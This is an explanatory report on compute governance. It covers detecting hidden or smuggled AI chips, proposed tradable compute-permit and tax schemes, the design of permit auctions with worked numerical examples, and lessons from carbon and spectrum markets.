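### Compute outside the scheme

Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of older chips, based on chipmakers' sales records and any government registers. Owners would then return some of the chips for retrofitting. A few large companies own most AI chips, so the census could cover the great majority fairly easily. Finding the rest would be much harder, partly because a government could press its companies to falsify their records. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute already smuggled into China is equal to about 4% of the world's AI compute.

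A government could also put chips in a hidden data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them, but it can't rule out that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 would go undetected. According to the paper, finding hidden sites is the hardest part of verification because smaller sites give off weaker signals, whereas a check on a known chip works equally well in small and large data centres.

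At the speed assumed in the first section, a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Several smaller sites could also carry out a large training run together over long-distance links. Scher and Thiergart consider this possibility for sites of about 5,000 chips, and would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding buildings.

One of the main uncertainties in compute governance is how well this kind of distributed training works. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used proper AI chips in different places. But the methods are improving, and training runs that use them can be hard to notice. For example, the computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only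 once every 38 minutes.

A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that training BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory look like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each company would see only its own part, so the companies would have to share information to detect the full run.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that distributed training will lose almost no efficiency, to test whether their schemes would still work. Aarne and Petrie, however, think it will probably never be feasible to train a leading model across large numbers of home computers. Both could be right, since linking twenty hidden data centres is far easier than linking millions of laptops.

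Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A that training one leading model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably organise that, but not in secret. Under the plan, consumer devices would become a problem if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. At present growth rates that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. Governments could then limit production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI.

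Gaming graphics cards are a harder case, because the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips for AI work. Aarne and Petrie would still probably exempt them. They doubt there are enough of these cards for a large secret cluster, and anyone buying a large share of them would be conspicuous. Small groups could still use the cards to run or adjust existing models. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be a minor threat as long as powerful models stay locked inside protected hardware, but models whose weights anyone can download don't have that protection.

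### How much a scheme could tolerate

No scheme will find every chip, so its designers have to decide how much unmonitored compute is acceptable. Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to its summary. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be 225,000 H100-equivalents. A cheater who could gather all of them into one project would be able to do 10^27 FLOP in about four months. If only 0.1% of compute were unmonitored, which is the AI Futures Project's most optimistic figure, a cheater would have 15,000 H100-equivalents and need more than five years for the same computation.

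Better algorithms would shorten the five years. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves each year, the cheat could wait two years and then train an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute in 16 months. The whole project would take about three years and four months.

The acceptable amount therefore depends on what the rules are meant to do. If lawful developers can keep building larger models, a cheat with 0.1% of the world's compute will probably stay far behind them. Aarne and Petrie rely on this argument, expecting that those with the most compute will also have the best models and can use them to defend against weaker ones. The argument is less convincing if governments freeze the size of models, because lawful models then stop improving while the cheat catches up.

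Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to ensure that people understand the newest AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They don't think it can hold AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely. The Plan A summary similarly assumes about ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible.

An agreement might survive some risk of cheating. In a simple game-theory model, Petrie and colleagues find that states would have reason to keep an agreement even if breaking it gave them up to a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance. This assumes that they see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncoordinated development and consider winning no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. The model leaves out a great deal, and nobody can measure what a government believes about these odds. But if it is roughly right, the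 verifier may not need to find every hidden chip, as long as it can detect a violation before the cheat gets too far ahead.

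## What compute permit schemes have been proposed?

The devices described so far could help a regulator check or enforce a limit on compute, but someone still has to choose the limit and decide who may use how much. Three proposals from 2026 would cap compute and divide it through tradable permits. Joel Christoph wants to reward developers for making training safer. The AI Futures Project wants to restrain an economic boom driven by AI, while Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi want to save energy and help smaller companies compete. No government has adopted any of these schemes.

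### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph, an economist at the Harvard Kennedy School, would cap only training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and would limit the total compute these runs may use in a given period. A developer planning such a run would need permits, counted in units of compute, and could trade them with other developers. Christoph expects the regulator to hold auctions, but doesn't say whether it should auction every permit.

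The risk multiplier feeds directly into what a run costs:

permit cost = compute (FLOP) × risk multiplier × price per FLOP

Suppose permits cost $1 per 10^18 FLOP (an invented price) and a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP. With a multiplier of 1, the permits would cost $100 million. If independent evaluators thought the developer's safeguards were strong and gave it a multiplier of 0.8, the cost would fall to $80 million. With weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, it would be $150 million.

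The developer with weak safeguards could therefore save $70 million by improving its rating to 0.8, so it would make sense to spend up to that amount on security and testing. At the chip speed assumed in the first section, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million if a chip cost $2 an hour to rent. Permits at the worse rating would more than double the total cost of the run.

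The multiplier also changes how much total compute the cap allows. If the regulator issued permits for 10^27 FLOP and every run had a multiplier of 0.8, developers could do 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in total. If every run had a multiplier of 1.5, they could do only 6.7 × 10^26. Generous ratings would therefore loosen the cap without a formal decision to raise it, and developers would have an incentive worth millions of dollars to lobby for them. Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules, which make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that bank regulators face similar problems with gaming.

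Timing is also a difficulty, because a developer needs to know its multiplier before it buys permits, but evaluators can't test the model until it has been trained. They could rate the developer's security and its earlier models first, then adjust the bill after training. Christoph doesn't say how this would work.

The scheme's audits and penalties are meant to make complying cheaper than cheating, but he gives no figures for the penalties, the cap or the multipliers.

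Christoph is encouraged by the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Other policies, such as support for renewable energy, contributed to that fall. Early mistakes may also be harder to correct in a compute market. If permits were too cheap for two years, developers could train dangerous models in the meantime, and tightening the cap afterwards would not remove those models.

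### Plan A's permits for compute and robots

The AI Futures Project published Plan A, its recommended scenario for delaying superintelligence, on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. The AI Futures Project intends the scenario to predict the effects of its recommended policies, not what governments will do. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, report that the authors see a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens.

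In the scenario, AI and robots soon make the economy grow so fast that growth becomes a security problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of the United States growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and the United States could easily overwhelm China. Both countries therefore have a reason to limit growth. They confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, which all parties monitor, and cap the production of robots and compute.

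The cap would still allow very rapid growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario, says production would be limited to "only" fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, the latter more than 300 times the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026.

Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, but Rodriguez and Cox describe a cap of one doubling a year. The two figures probably measure different things. An economy can grow more slowly than its stock of machines, and the scenario's economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, which is close to one doubling.

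*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* proposes requiring companies to have permits to add chips or robots. Governments would auction the permits, and owners could trade them freely. In the paper's scenario, demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000, which would make permits for all 80 million American robots worth $16 trillion. The proceeds would pay for a citizens' dividend, so the paper treats the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital that funds a basic income.

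The permits work better for chips than for robots. Regulators can compare chips by their FLOP/s, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges in its *Plan A* follow-up on further research that robots have no natural measure of performance. If each robot needed one permit whatever its size, manufacturers could evade the cap by building fewer, more powerful robots. The AI Futures Project is asking for a better unit for robot permits, or another way to limit growth.

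The reviewer expects dividing the cap between countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. But if the robot cap is also meant to protect workers, 2032 may be too late, because the reviewer's median forecast for a large shock to employment is 2031.

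Each country would regulate its own companies, so it would presumably also set the penalties for using chips or robots without a permit. A country that broke the agreement would face a much greater threat, because the United States and China would each keep the ability to destroy the other's compute if the deal collapsed. The scenario also includes provisions for bombing robots or having them destroy themselves.

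Plan A caps compute, but it relies more on limiting how capable models may become and on slowing research into better algorithms. The amount of compute keeps growing under the plan. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra compute "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch it to AI research if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo accepts that a new race might then start with ten or even a hundred times more compute than without a deal. In response, he proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement.

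An alternative would be to restrict compute much more tightly. In its follow-up, the AI Futures Project says this would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms. It estimates that a tenfold cut in compute for AI research would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a factor of about six (80% range 3.5 to 8). In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

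### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* is the only one of the three schemes that exempts training. They think a cap on all AI computing would be harsh and would damage research. Inference brings in most of the revenue and accounts for a large share of AI's emissions. Their scheme would limit the power companies use to run models for customers, and would apply only to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP.

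The regulator would give the allowances away, because Bornstein and Bedi worry that companies would move abroad if they had to buy them. Each company's allowance comes from a formula that carbon markets already use:

A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowance, and O is its output, the FLOP it uses for inference. B is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before.

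Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of compute, and two companies each do 100 units of inference. Both receive 100 allowances. The more efficient company needs only 0.8 units of power per unit of compute, so it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20 or save them for a later year. The other needs 1.25, so it must buy 25 allowances or cut its inference to 80 units. A company that exceeds its allowances faces heavy penalties.

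The formula has a serious weakness as a cap because O has no upper limit. If both companies doubled their inference, they would eventually receive twice as many allowances. Lowering the benchmark, B, wouldn't necessarily help, because companies could do the same amount of computing or more if B fell only as fast as they became more efficient. Unless the regulator scales everyone's allowances down to fit a fixed total, the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than a cap.

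Basing allowances on output also favours large companies. Bornstein and Bedi defend this by arguing that equal allowances would force a company like OpenAI to turn users away. But a small company that is 20% more efficient than the benchmark would have few allowances to sell, which limits how much the scheme could help it compete.

### What the efficiency model proves

*AI Cap-and-Trade* includes a proof that a company uses fewer FLOP under the scheme. It assumes that a company chooses its amount of compute, x, to maximise:

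u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

The term x^(−k) stands for the model's errors, which fall as the company uses more compute, and k determines how quickly they fall. The cost of each unit of compute is a. The company keeps adding compute until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost, which gives:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose the company can buy or sell allowances at a price b for each unit of compute. Every unit it uses is one it can't sell, or one it has to buy, so the real cost of a unit rises from a to a + b. The company then chooses:

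x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Since b is greater than zero, x is smaller than before. For example, if k is 1 and a is 0.01, a company with no cap uses 10 units of compute. If b is also 0.01, the company uses about 7.1 units under the scheme, or 29% less. The size of its allowance does not change how much compute the company uses, but in this example an allowance above about 8.3 units leaves it better off than it was without the scheme.

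The proof is correct, but it relies on strong assumptions: the price is fixed, everyone obeys the rules, compute always costs the same per unit, and companies care only about errors and costs. The model has no customers or competitors. It also covers only one year, so it leaves out how using more compute now would earn a company a larger allowance later, which would weaken the incentive to cut back.

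The proof's most important assumption is that allowances have a price above zero. If every company in the example received 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and each company would go back to using 10 units. The proof shows that a price on compute reduces its use, but not that this way of giving out allowances would produce a price.

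| | Christoph | AI Futures Project | *AI Cap-and-Trade* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safer training | Slower industrial growth, no arms race | Less energy use, more competition |
| What the cap limits | Compute for high-stakes training | Production of AI chips and robots | Power for inference |
| Who needs permits | Developers of high-stakes models | Companies adding chips or robots | Companies above a set number of FLOP |
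| First allocation | Auction | Sale to the highest bidder | Free, by formula |
| Trading | Yes | Yes | Yes, and companies can save allowances |
| Violations | Random audits and escalating penalties | National penalties for companies, possible loss of compute for countries | Heavy penalties, possibly a smaller allowance next year |

### Licences and limits without trading

A government could also control training without creating a market. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests risk assessments and advance approval for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would judge each run separately, so every developer that passed could train. A government could limit the number of runs by auctioning a fixed number of approvals, which would make them permits counted in training runs instead of FLOP.

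*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a compute ceiling that no training run may exceed. This would limit the size of each run, whereas a tradable cap limits the total compute used across all runs. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP a year, one company could buy every permit and use them all on a single run. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run would prevent that, but would allow any number of smaller runs. A regulator that wanted to limit both run size and total compute could combine a ceiling with a cap.

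*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes that companies be required to reduce the share of their compute that goes to improving AI capabilities and use more of it for customers and safety research. Companies would disclose what they use their chips for, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, roughly estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A.

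This proposal has no tradable permits, and trading might work against it. If a company sold its right to do capabilities research, it would slow down and the buyer would speed up. If the danger comes from the fastest company, a market could increase that danger even if total research stayed the same.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute each company uses for internal research, a tax that rises with use below that cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs as a backstop.

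*AI Cap-and-Trade* also mentions a refundable deposit. A developer would pay it before training and get it back with interest if the model had caused no safety problems after a set period. This could reward safety more directly than a permit, because the refund would depend on what happened rather than on an evaluator's forecast. But a deposit can't undo a catastrophe, and a developer that expected one model to make it dominant might be willing to lose the money.

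### Taxes on compute

A tax of $1 per 10^18 FLOP would add the same $100 million to a 10^26 FLOP run as permits at that price. Under a tax, the government sets the price and companies decide how much compute to use, while under a cap, the government sets the total amount and the market decides the price. If companies valued compute much more than the government expected, a tax would hardly slow them down, whereas a cap would still limit their use and permits would become expensive.

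Most supporters of AI taxes are concerned about jobs and public finances. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants a tax on computing power, and that the economist Simon Johnson considers it a sensible option for slowing automation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer a token tax, a charge on the output of AI models when companies sell it. They argue that governments could enforce it with existing compute governance tools. But a tax on sales would miss the compute a company uses to run models for its own research, which *How should you slow down AI progress* describes as the most important compute to limit.

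Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objects that a general compute tax would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and could drive AI development out of the United States, according to PYMNTS. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that automation will create jobs by lowering prices and raising demand, so governments should help workers retrain instead of slowing AI. Restrepo's objection about slowing other uses also applies to permits that cover all hardware, as in Plan A. It applies much less to Christoph's scheme, which would exempt small runs and could charge less for safe ones.

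The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that a tax high enough to sharply cut AI use shrinks the activity it is supposed to raise money from, while one that raises a lot of money probably won't slow AI much. A government that relied on permit auctions for income would have a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether to tighten the cap.

### Where the aims conflict

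Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users' prompts, about ten times as much as the training run in Christoph's example. Christoph's scheme would require permits only for the training run, while Bornstein and Bedi's would require allowances only for answering prompts. Their scheme could even encourage training, because making inference more expensive gives a company with spare chips a reason to use them for something else.

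Energy charges would have little effect on dangerous training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. An H100 cluster draws 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so the 10^26 FLOP run would use about 87 million kilowatt-hours and incur about $4.5 million in tax. The permits in the Christoph example would cost at least 18 times as much.

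A safety rule could also increase the activity that an energy rule tries to reduce. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, if the same company's allowance were based on its past inference, it would at first have to buy allowances for most of the extra inference, so following the safety rule would cost it money.

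One argument for taking compute from customers comes from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models a company that needs more compute for safety research and can take it from either customers or capabilities research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking compute from customers early on reduces it to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they are not a forecast. But they suggest that limiting inference could help with safety if the freed compute went to safety research, which Bornstein and Bedi's scheme has no mechanism to ensure.

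The deepest conflict is over efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed methods that needed much less compute while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. They see this as a success that permits should encourage, but a regulator trying to slow dangerous training would see it as a way around the cap, because a developer with better algorithms can train a more capable model with the same number of permits. Any cap that makes compute expensive gives developers a reason to find such algorithms. To address this, Plan A would also restrict algorithmic research. Christoph's scheme has no equivalent restriction, so the regulator would have to keep tightening the cap as algorithms improved.

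A government could set separate caps for training and inference, each with its own permit price. It would then need to know which chips were used for each, and a company would have a reason to report its work as whichever use had the cheaper permits.

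## How would an auction allocate the permits?

The simplest way to sell compute permits is a sealed-bid, uniform-price auction. Each bidder privately tells the regulator how many permits it wants and the most it would pay for each one. The regulator accepts the highest bids first and works down until the permits run out. All the winners pay the same price for each permit, equal to the highest rejected bid.

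Suppose a regulator sells 100 permits for the coming year, each good for 10^25 FLOP, so the cap is 10^27 FLOP. One permit covers roughly one of the month-long runs in the first section. Four developers bid, with prices in millions of dollars:

| Bidder | Permits wanted | Bid per permit | Permits won | Total payment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 9 | 50 | 350 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 40 | 280 | 40 |
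| C | 30 | 7 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B get everything they asked for, which leaves 10 permits for C. The regulator rejects C's bid of $7 million each for another 20 permits, and that bid sets the price per permit for every winner. A bidder's surplus is what its permits are worth to it minus what it pays, so A's surplus is 50 × ($9 million − $7 million) = $100 million.

The example assumes that everyone bids honestly. A company that wants only one permit has no reason to bid dishonestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it pays. But a company that wants many permits can change the price by changing how many it asks for.

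### Asking for too little

If A asks for only 30 permits, the regulator can satisfy A, B and C in full. The highest rejected bid is now D's, so the price falls to $2 million. A's surplus rises to 30 × (9 − 2) = $210 million, more than double what it earned by bidding honestly.

Economists call this demand reduction. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel and Cramton, 1998) shows that it can cause large bidders to lose to smaller ones who value the goods less. Here C gets 20 permits that were each worth $2 million more to A, a loss of $40 million in value. If permits are tradable, A might buy them from C later, but the government would still have collected only $200 million instead of $700 million.

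A has to estimate its rivals' bids accurately. If it asked for 31 permits, the regulator would have to reject one of C's bids, the price would stay at $7 million, and A's surplus would fall to $62 million. B could also bring the price down to $2 million by asking for 20 permits instead of 40, but it would earn twice as much if A cut its request instead. If both cut their requests, no bids would be rejected, and without a minimum price the permits would be free.

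Something similar happened in Germany in 1999, when the phone companies Mannesmann and T-Mobil were the main bidders for ten blocks of radio spectrum. Each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz for five blocks and 20 million for the other five. Since 18.18 million plus 10% is about 20 million, this looked like an offer to split the spectrum. T-Mobil bid 20 million for the cheaper five, and the auction ended after two rounds. Sealed bids make such signals harder to send, but developers that met in an auction every year would soon learn each other's bidding habits.

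### Buying too much

A could also ask for 60 permits at $9 million. A and B would then take all 100, and C would get none. The price would stay at $7 million, because C's bid would still be the highest one rejected.

If A has no use for the extra ten permits, buying them costs it $70 million and reduces its surplus to $30 million. That is a bad deal in a single auction, but it might be a cheap way to stop C from training a competing model. A might also buy the extra permits innocently, as insurance against a run that takes more compute than planned, but C would still be shut out.

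Neither tactic breaks the cap. When A asks for too little, other developers use the permits, and when it buys too much, ten permits go unused. But a low price would weaken a scheme like Christoph's, in which safer developers need fewer permits. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 15 permits at a risk multiplier of 1.5 and eight at 0.8. The lower multiplier therefore saves $49 million when permits are $7 million each, but only $14 million when they are $2 million. Shutting out competitors would also concentrate advanced AI in fewer companies, which many people consider a danger in itself.

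### Why AI developers could move the price

Adding bidders or units to an auction can significantly decrease demand reduction, according to *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014). A regulator could easily create more units by dividing each permit into a thousand smaller ones. But this alone wouldn't help in the example, because A could still lower the price by cutting its request by 40%.

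The regulator can't easily create more bidders. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes the market for the most advanced AI as an oligopoly. A cap that covered only the largest training runs would have fewer bidders than one that covered all AI chips.

Making each winner pay its own bid would not reliably solve the problem. In a later paper with the same title, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) found that large bidders distort their bids under both pricing rules, and that neither rule is consistently better for efficiency or revenue. In *Large Auctions with a Large Bidder*, Baisa and Burkett (2017) found that a big buyer competing with many small ones prefers paying its own bid, which gives a regulator worried about big buyers no reason to choose that rule.

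A Vickrey auction removes a bidder's reason to ask for too few permits. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of its purchase. If A did not bid, the others would get permits worth $570 million to them. When A buys 50 permits, the others get permits worth $390 million, so A pays the difference of $180 million. If A asked for only 30, it would pay $40 million, but its surplus would fall from $270 million to $230 million.

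A Vickrey auction would, however, charge bidders different prices for identical permits, which would be hard to defend in public. A would pay $3.6 million per permit, B $4.5 million and C $2 million. The government would collect $380 million, well below the $700 million from honest bids at a uniform price. A could also exclude C by buying ten extra permits, which would still cost it $70 million.

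### Testing the remedies

**Purchase limits** prevent one company from buying everything. A limit of 50 permits would stop A from asking for 60, but A could still cut its request to 30. A limit of 30 would be worse. A, B and C would each get 30, and the last ten would go to D, the company that values them least. The price would fall to $2 million even without any scheming by the bidders.

California's carbon auctions limit most regulated companies to 25% of the permits on sale. With only four bidders, that limit would leave five of the 100 compute permits unsold. The regulator would also have to count purchases by a developer's subsidiaries toward its limit, and perhaps purchases by cloud companies on its behalf.

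**Reserved lots** protect small companies more directly. Suppose the regulator sets aside 20 permits for C and D and sells the other 80 to A and B. C gets all 20 reserved permits, but A and B face no other bidders in the main auction. If A cut its request from 50 to 40, they could take all 80 permits with no rejected bid, so they would pay nothing unless the auction had a minimum price.

A price floor is the best defence against demand reduction. With a floor of $6 million, A would earn only $90 million by asking for 30 permits, less than the $100 million it earns by bidding honestly. But the regulator has to set the floor without knowing what the permits are worth to each bidder. At $7.5 million, C would drop out and ten permits would go unsold. Leaving some permits unsold is a smaller mistake than selling them all for almost nothing, at least if the cap is meant for safety.

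**A price ceiling** works only if the regulator sells extra permits at that price. With a ceiling of $6 million, C could buy all 30 permits it wanted, and A couldn't shut it out. But total sales would rise to 120 permits, 20% above the cap. A regulator could instead hold back a small, fixed reserve to release when prices are high. That would offer less protection against high prices but keep a firm limit on compute.

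**Expiry dates** make it costly to keep buying permits without using them. If permits last a year, A has to spend another $70 million every year to exclude C. Expiry dates also prevent developers from stockpiling permits for one enormous run. Companies might rush to use permits just before they expire, so a regulator could stagger the dates.

A sensible design would probably combine a price floor, a fairly loose purchase limit and permits that expire, but none of these would make an auction with four bidders as competitive as one with hundreds.

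### Free permits and taxes

The regulator could also give the permits away. One common method is grandfathering, which bases each company's share on its past use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the formula as:

A = γ × H

Here A is a developer's allowance, H is its historical use, and γ is a fraction that the regulator lowers over time. Suppose the first three developers used 60, 50 and 15 permits' worth of compute last year. With γ at 0.8, they would receive 48, 40 and 12 permits. The first developer wants 50, so it could buy two from the third. They would then hold 50, 40 and 10 permits, the same allocation as in the honest auction.

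Grandfathering differs from an auction in who gets the money. At $7 million each, the largest developer's 48 free permits would be worth $336 million. D is new and has no history of compute use, so it would receive none and would have to buy permits from its rivals. Companies that expected grandfathering would also have a reason to use more compute beforehand, to qualify for more permits. In the early years of the EU carbon market, power companies made large windfall profits because they received permits for free but still charged customers for their value. Since 2013 they have had to buy most of their permits.

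Free permits would at least give companies less reason to move abroad than auctioned ones. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that data-centre taxes could push computing to places with lower taxes unless governments act together, and auctions could have the same effect.

A tax has one clear advantage over an auction when there are only a few buyers. If the government charges $7 million for every 10^25 FLOP, A can't lower the price by using less compute or exclude C by using more. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that permits sold before companies build their hardware are harder to evade than a tax on hardware they already have.

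Taxes and auctions share another weakness when developers disagree about the risks. Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short in this case. A developer that dismisses the danger expects to gain more from a training run, so it will be more willing to pay the tax. In an auction, it would tend to outbid more cautious rivals.

### When a cap is better than a tax

If the regulator knew exactly how much each company valued compute, it could get the same result from a tax as from a cap. In practice it has to guess. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) examines which instrument does less damage when the guess is wrong.

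In the auction example, a tax of $7.5 million per permit's worth of compute would lead A and B to use a total of 90 permits' worth. At $6.5 million, C would use compute too, and the total would be 120. A small mistake in the tax would therefore raise compute use by a third.

Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax is:

Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

The quantity in the formula is the compute that companies give up. C″ measures how quickly the companies' cost of each further cut rises. B″ measures how the safety benefit of each further cut changes, and is negative because that benefit shrinks as the cuts get larger. σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about the companies' costs. A tax is better when Δ is positive, and a cap is better when it is negative.

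Suppose σ² is 4 and C″ is 2. Then Δ is +0.5 when B″ is −1, so a tax is better, and −2 when B″ is −6, so a cap is better. A cap is preferable when the harm from extra compute changes more steeply than its value to companies. Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Near that level, getting the quantity right matters more than keeping costs down.

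Many people worry that AI has a similar danger point, beyond which the harm would rise sharply. A cap seems better if we know where that point is, but a tax can be better if we don't. Suppose crossing it would cause $700 million of damage, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 permits' worth of compute. Each extra permit in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $7 million of expected harm. The expected harm therefore rises in a straight line, even though the actual harm would come all at once. In Weitzman's model, the best policy is then a tax of $7 million on each permit's worth of compute.

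If research narrowed the danger point to between 95 and 105 permits, each permit in that range would add ten percentage points to the chance of reaching it, or $70 million of expected harm. No developer in the example would pay that much, so a cap of 95 would be best. The case for a cap therefore depends on knowing roughly where the danger begins, and gets stronger as the estimate becomes more precise.

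There are still reasons to prefer a cap when the danger point is very uncertain. One, from a footnote in Weitzman's paper, is that a quantity limit gains an advantage when costs and benefits tend to rise together. This seems likely for AI, because a breakthrough that made models much more capable would make companies want more compute and could make that compute more dangerous. Under a fixed tax, companies would use more compute just when it may be more dangerous, while a cap would still limit the total.

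Weitzman also thought that setting prices could be a disastrous choice more often than setting quantities, so a cautious planner might prefer a quantity limit. The $700 million in the example is tiny compared with the harm people fear from AI. If that harm were human extinction, almost no added risk would be worth taking, and a tax high enough to reflect that would amount to a ban.

The main reason economists often recommend taxes for carbon dioxide applies less well to compute. Weitzman (2018, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*) explains that the damage comes from the total stock in the atmosphere, and a few years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to it. Compute grows much faster. If the amount used doubles every year, the latest year accounts for about half of all the compute ever used, so one year's mistake could matter a great deal.

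The same paper finds that, in its two-period model, either a fixed tax or a fixed cap always does better than letting companies save permits for later or borrow from future years. Saving permits could defeat a cap intended to avoid a danger point. If the cap were 100 permits a year and developers saved half of them for two years, they could use 200 permits' worth of compute in the third. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends allowing companies to save permits for pollutants that accumulate, but it isn't clear that the risks from AI build up in the same way.

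A regulator can combine a tax with a cap. Weitzman notes that a well-designed combination, such as a fixed price with limits on quantity, must do better than either alone. For compute, this could be a hard cap with a price floor. The floor would keep compute from becoming too cheap if demand was weaker than expected, and the cap would limit its use if demand was stronger.

### Lessons from carbon, spectrum and car permits

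The EU's carbon market shows the risk of setting a cap without good measurements. In 2005, companies received about 4% more permits than they needed. The price was around €30 per tonne in April 2006, but fell by more than half within weeks after the first verified emissions figures came out. Companies couldn't save these permits for use after 2007, so the permits were almost worthless by the end of that year.

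New permits replaced them in 2008, but a recession cut emissions and the surplus returned. By 2013 companies held about two billion unused permits, roughly a year's worth, and the price had fallen below €5. In 2019 the EU began moving surplus permits into a reserve, which reduced the number it auctioned. It also tightened the cap, and the price passed €100 for the first time in February 2023.

A compute regulator could avoid the first mistake by measuring actual use for a year before setting the cap. Correcting later mistakes as slowly as the EU did would be much riskier for compute than for carbon. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a fixed cap would allow 16 times as much effective compute after four years. The carbon market covers thousands of power stations and factories, so it offers little evidence on how a market with a handful of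 large buyers would behave.

Spectrum auctions are a closer match in this respect, because each country has only a few large phone companies. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) reports that governments have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from them since the first US auctions in 1994. Revenue depends heavily on competition. In 2000, Britain sold five mobile licences for £22.5 billion, or about €650 per person. Later that year Switzerland offered four licences, but mergers and joint bids left only four bidders, so it had to sell them for close to the minimum price, about €20 per person.

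American spectrum auctions also show how reserved lots can go wrong. In 1996 the US government set aside licences for smaller companies and let them pay in instalments. NextWave bid $4.7 billion and then went bankrupt, and legal disputes kept much of the spectrum out of use for years. Requiring the winners of compute permits to pay immediately would reduce this risk. If permits lasted one year, rather than the ten or more of a spectrum licence, a dispute would also tie up less compute. Spectrum auctions are least useful as a guide to setting the cap, because a spectrum regulator mainly has to prevent interference between users, not judge how much total use is safe.

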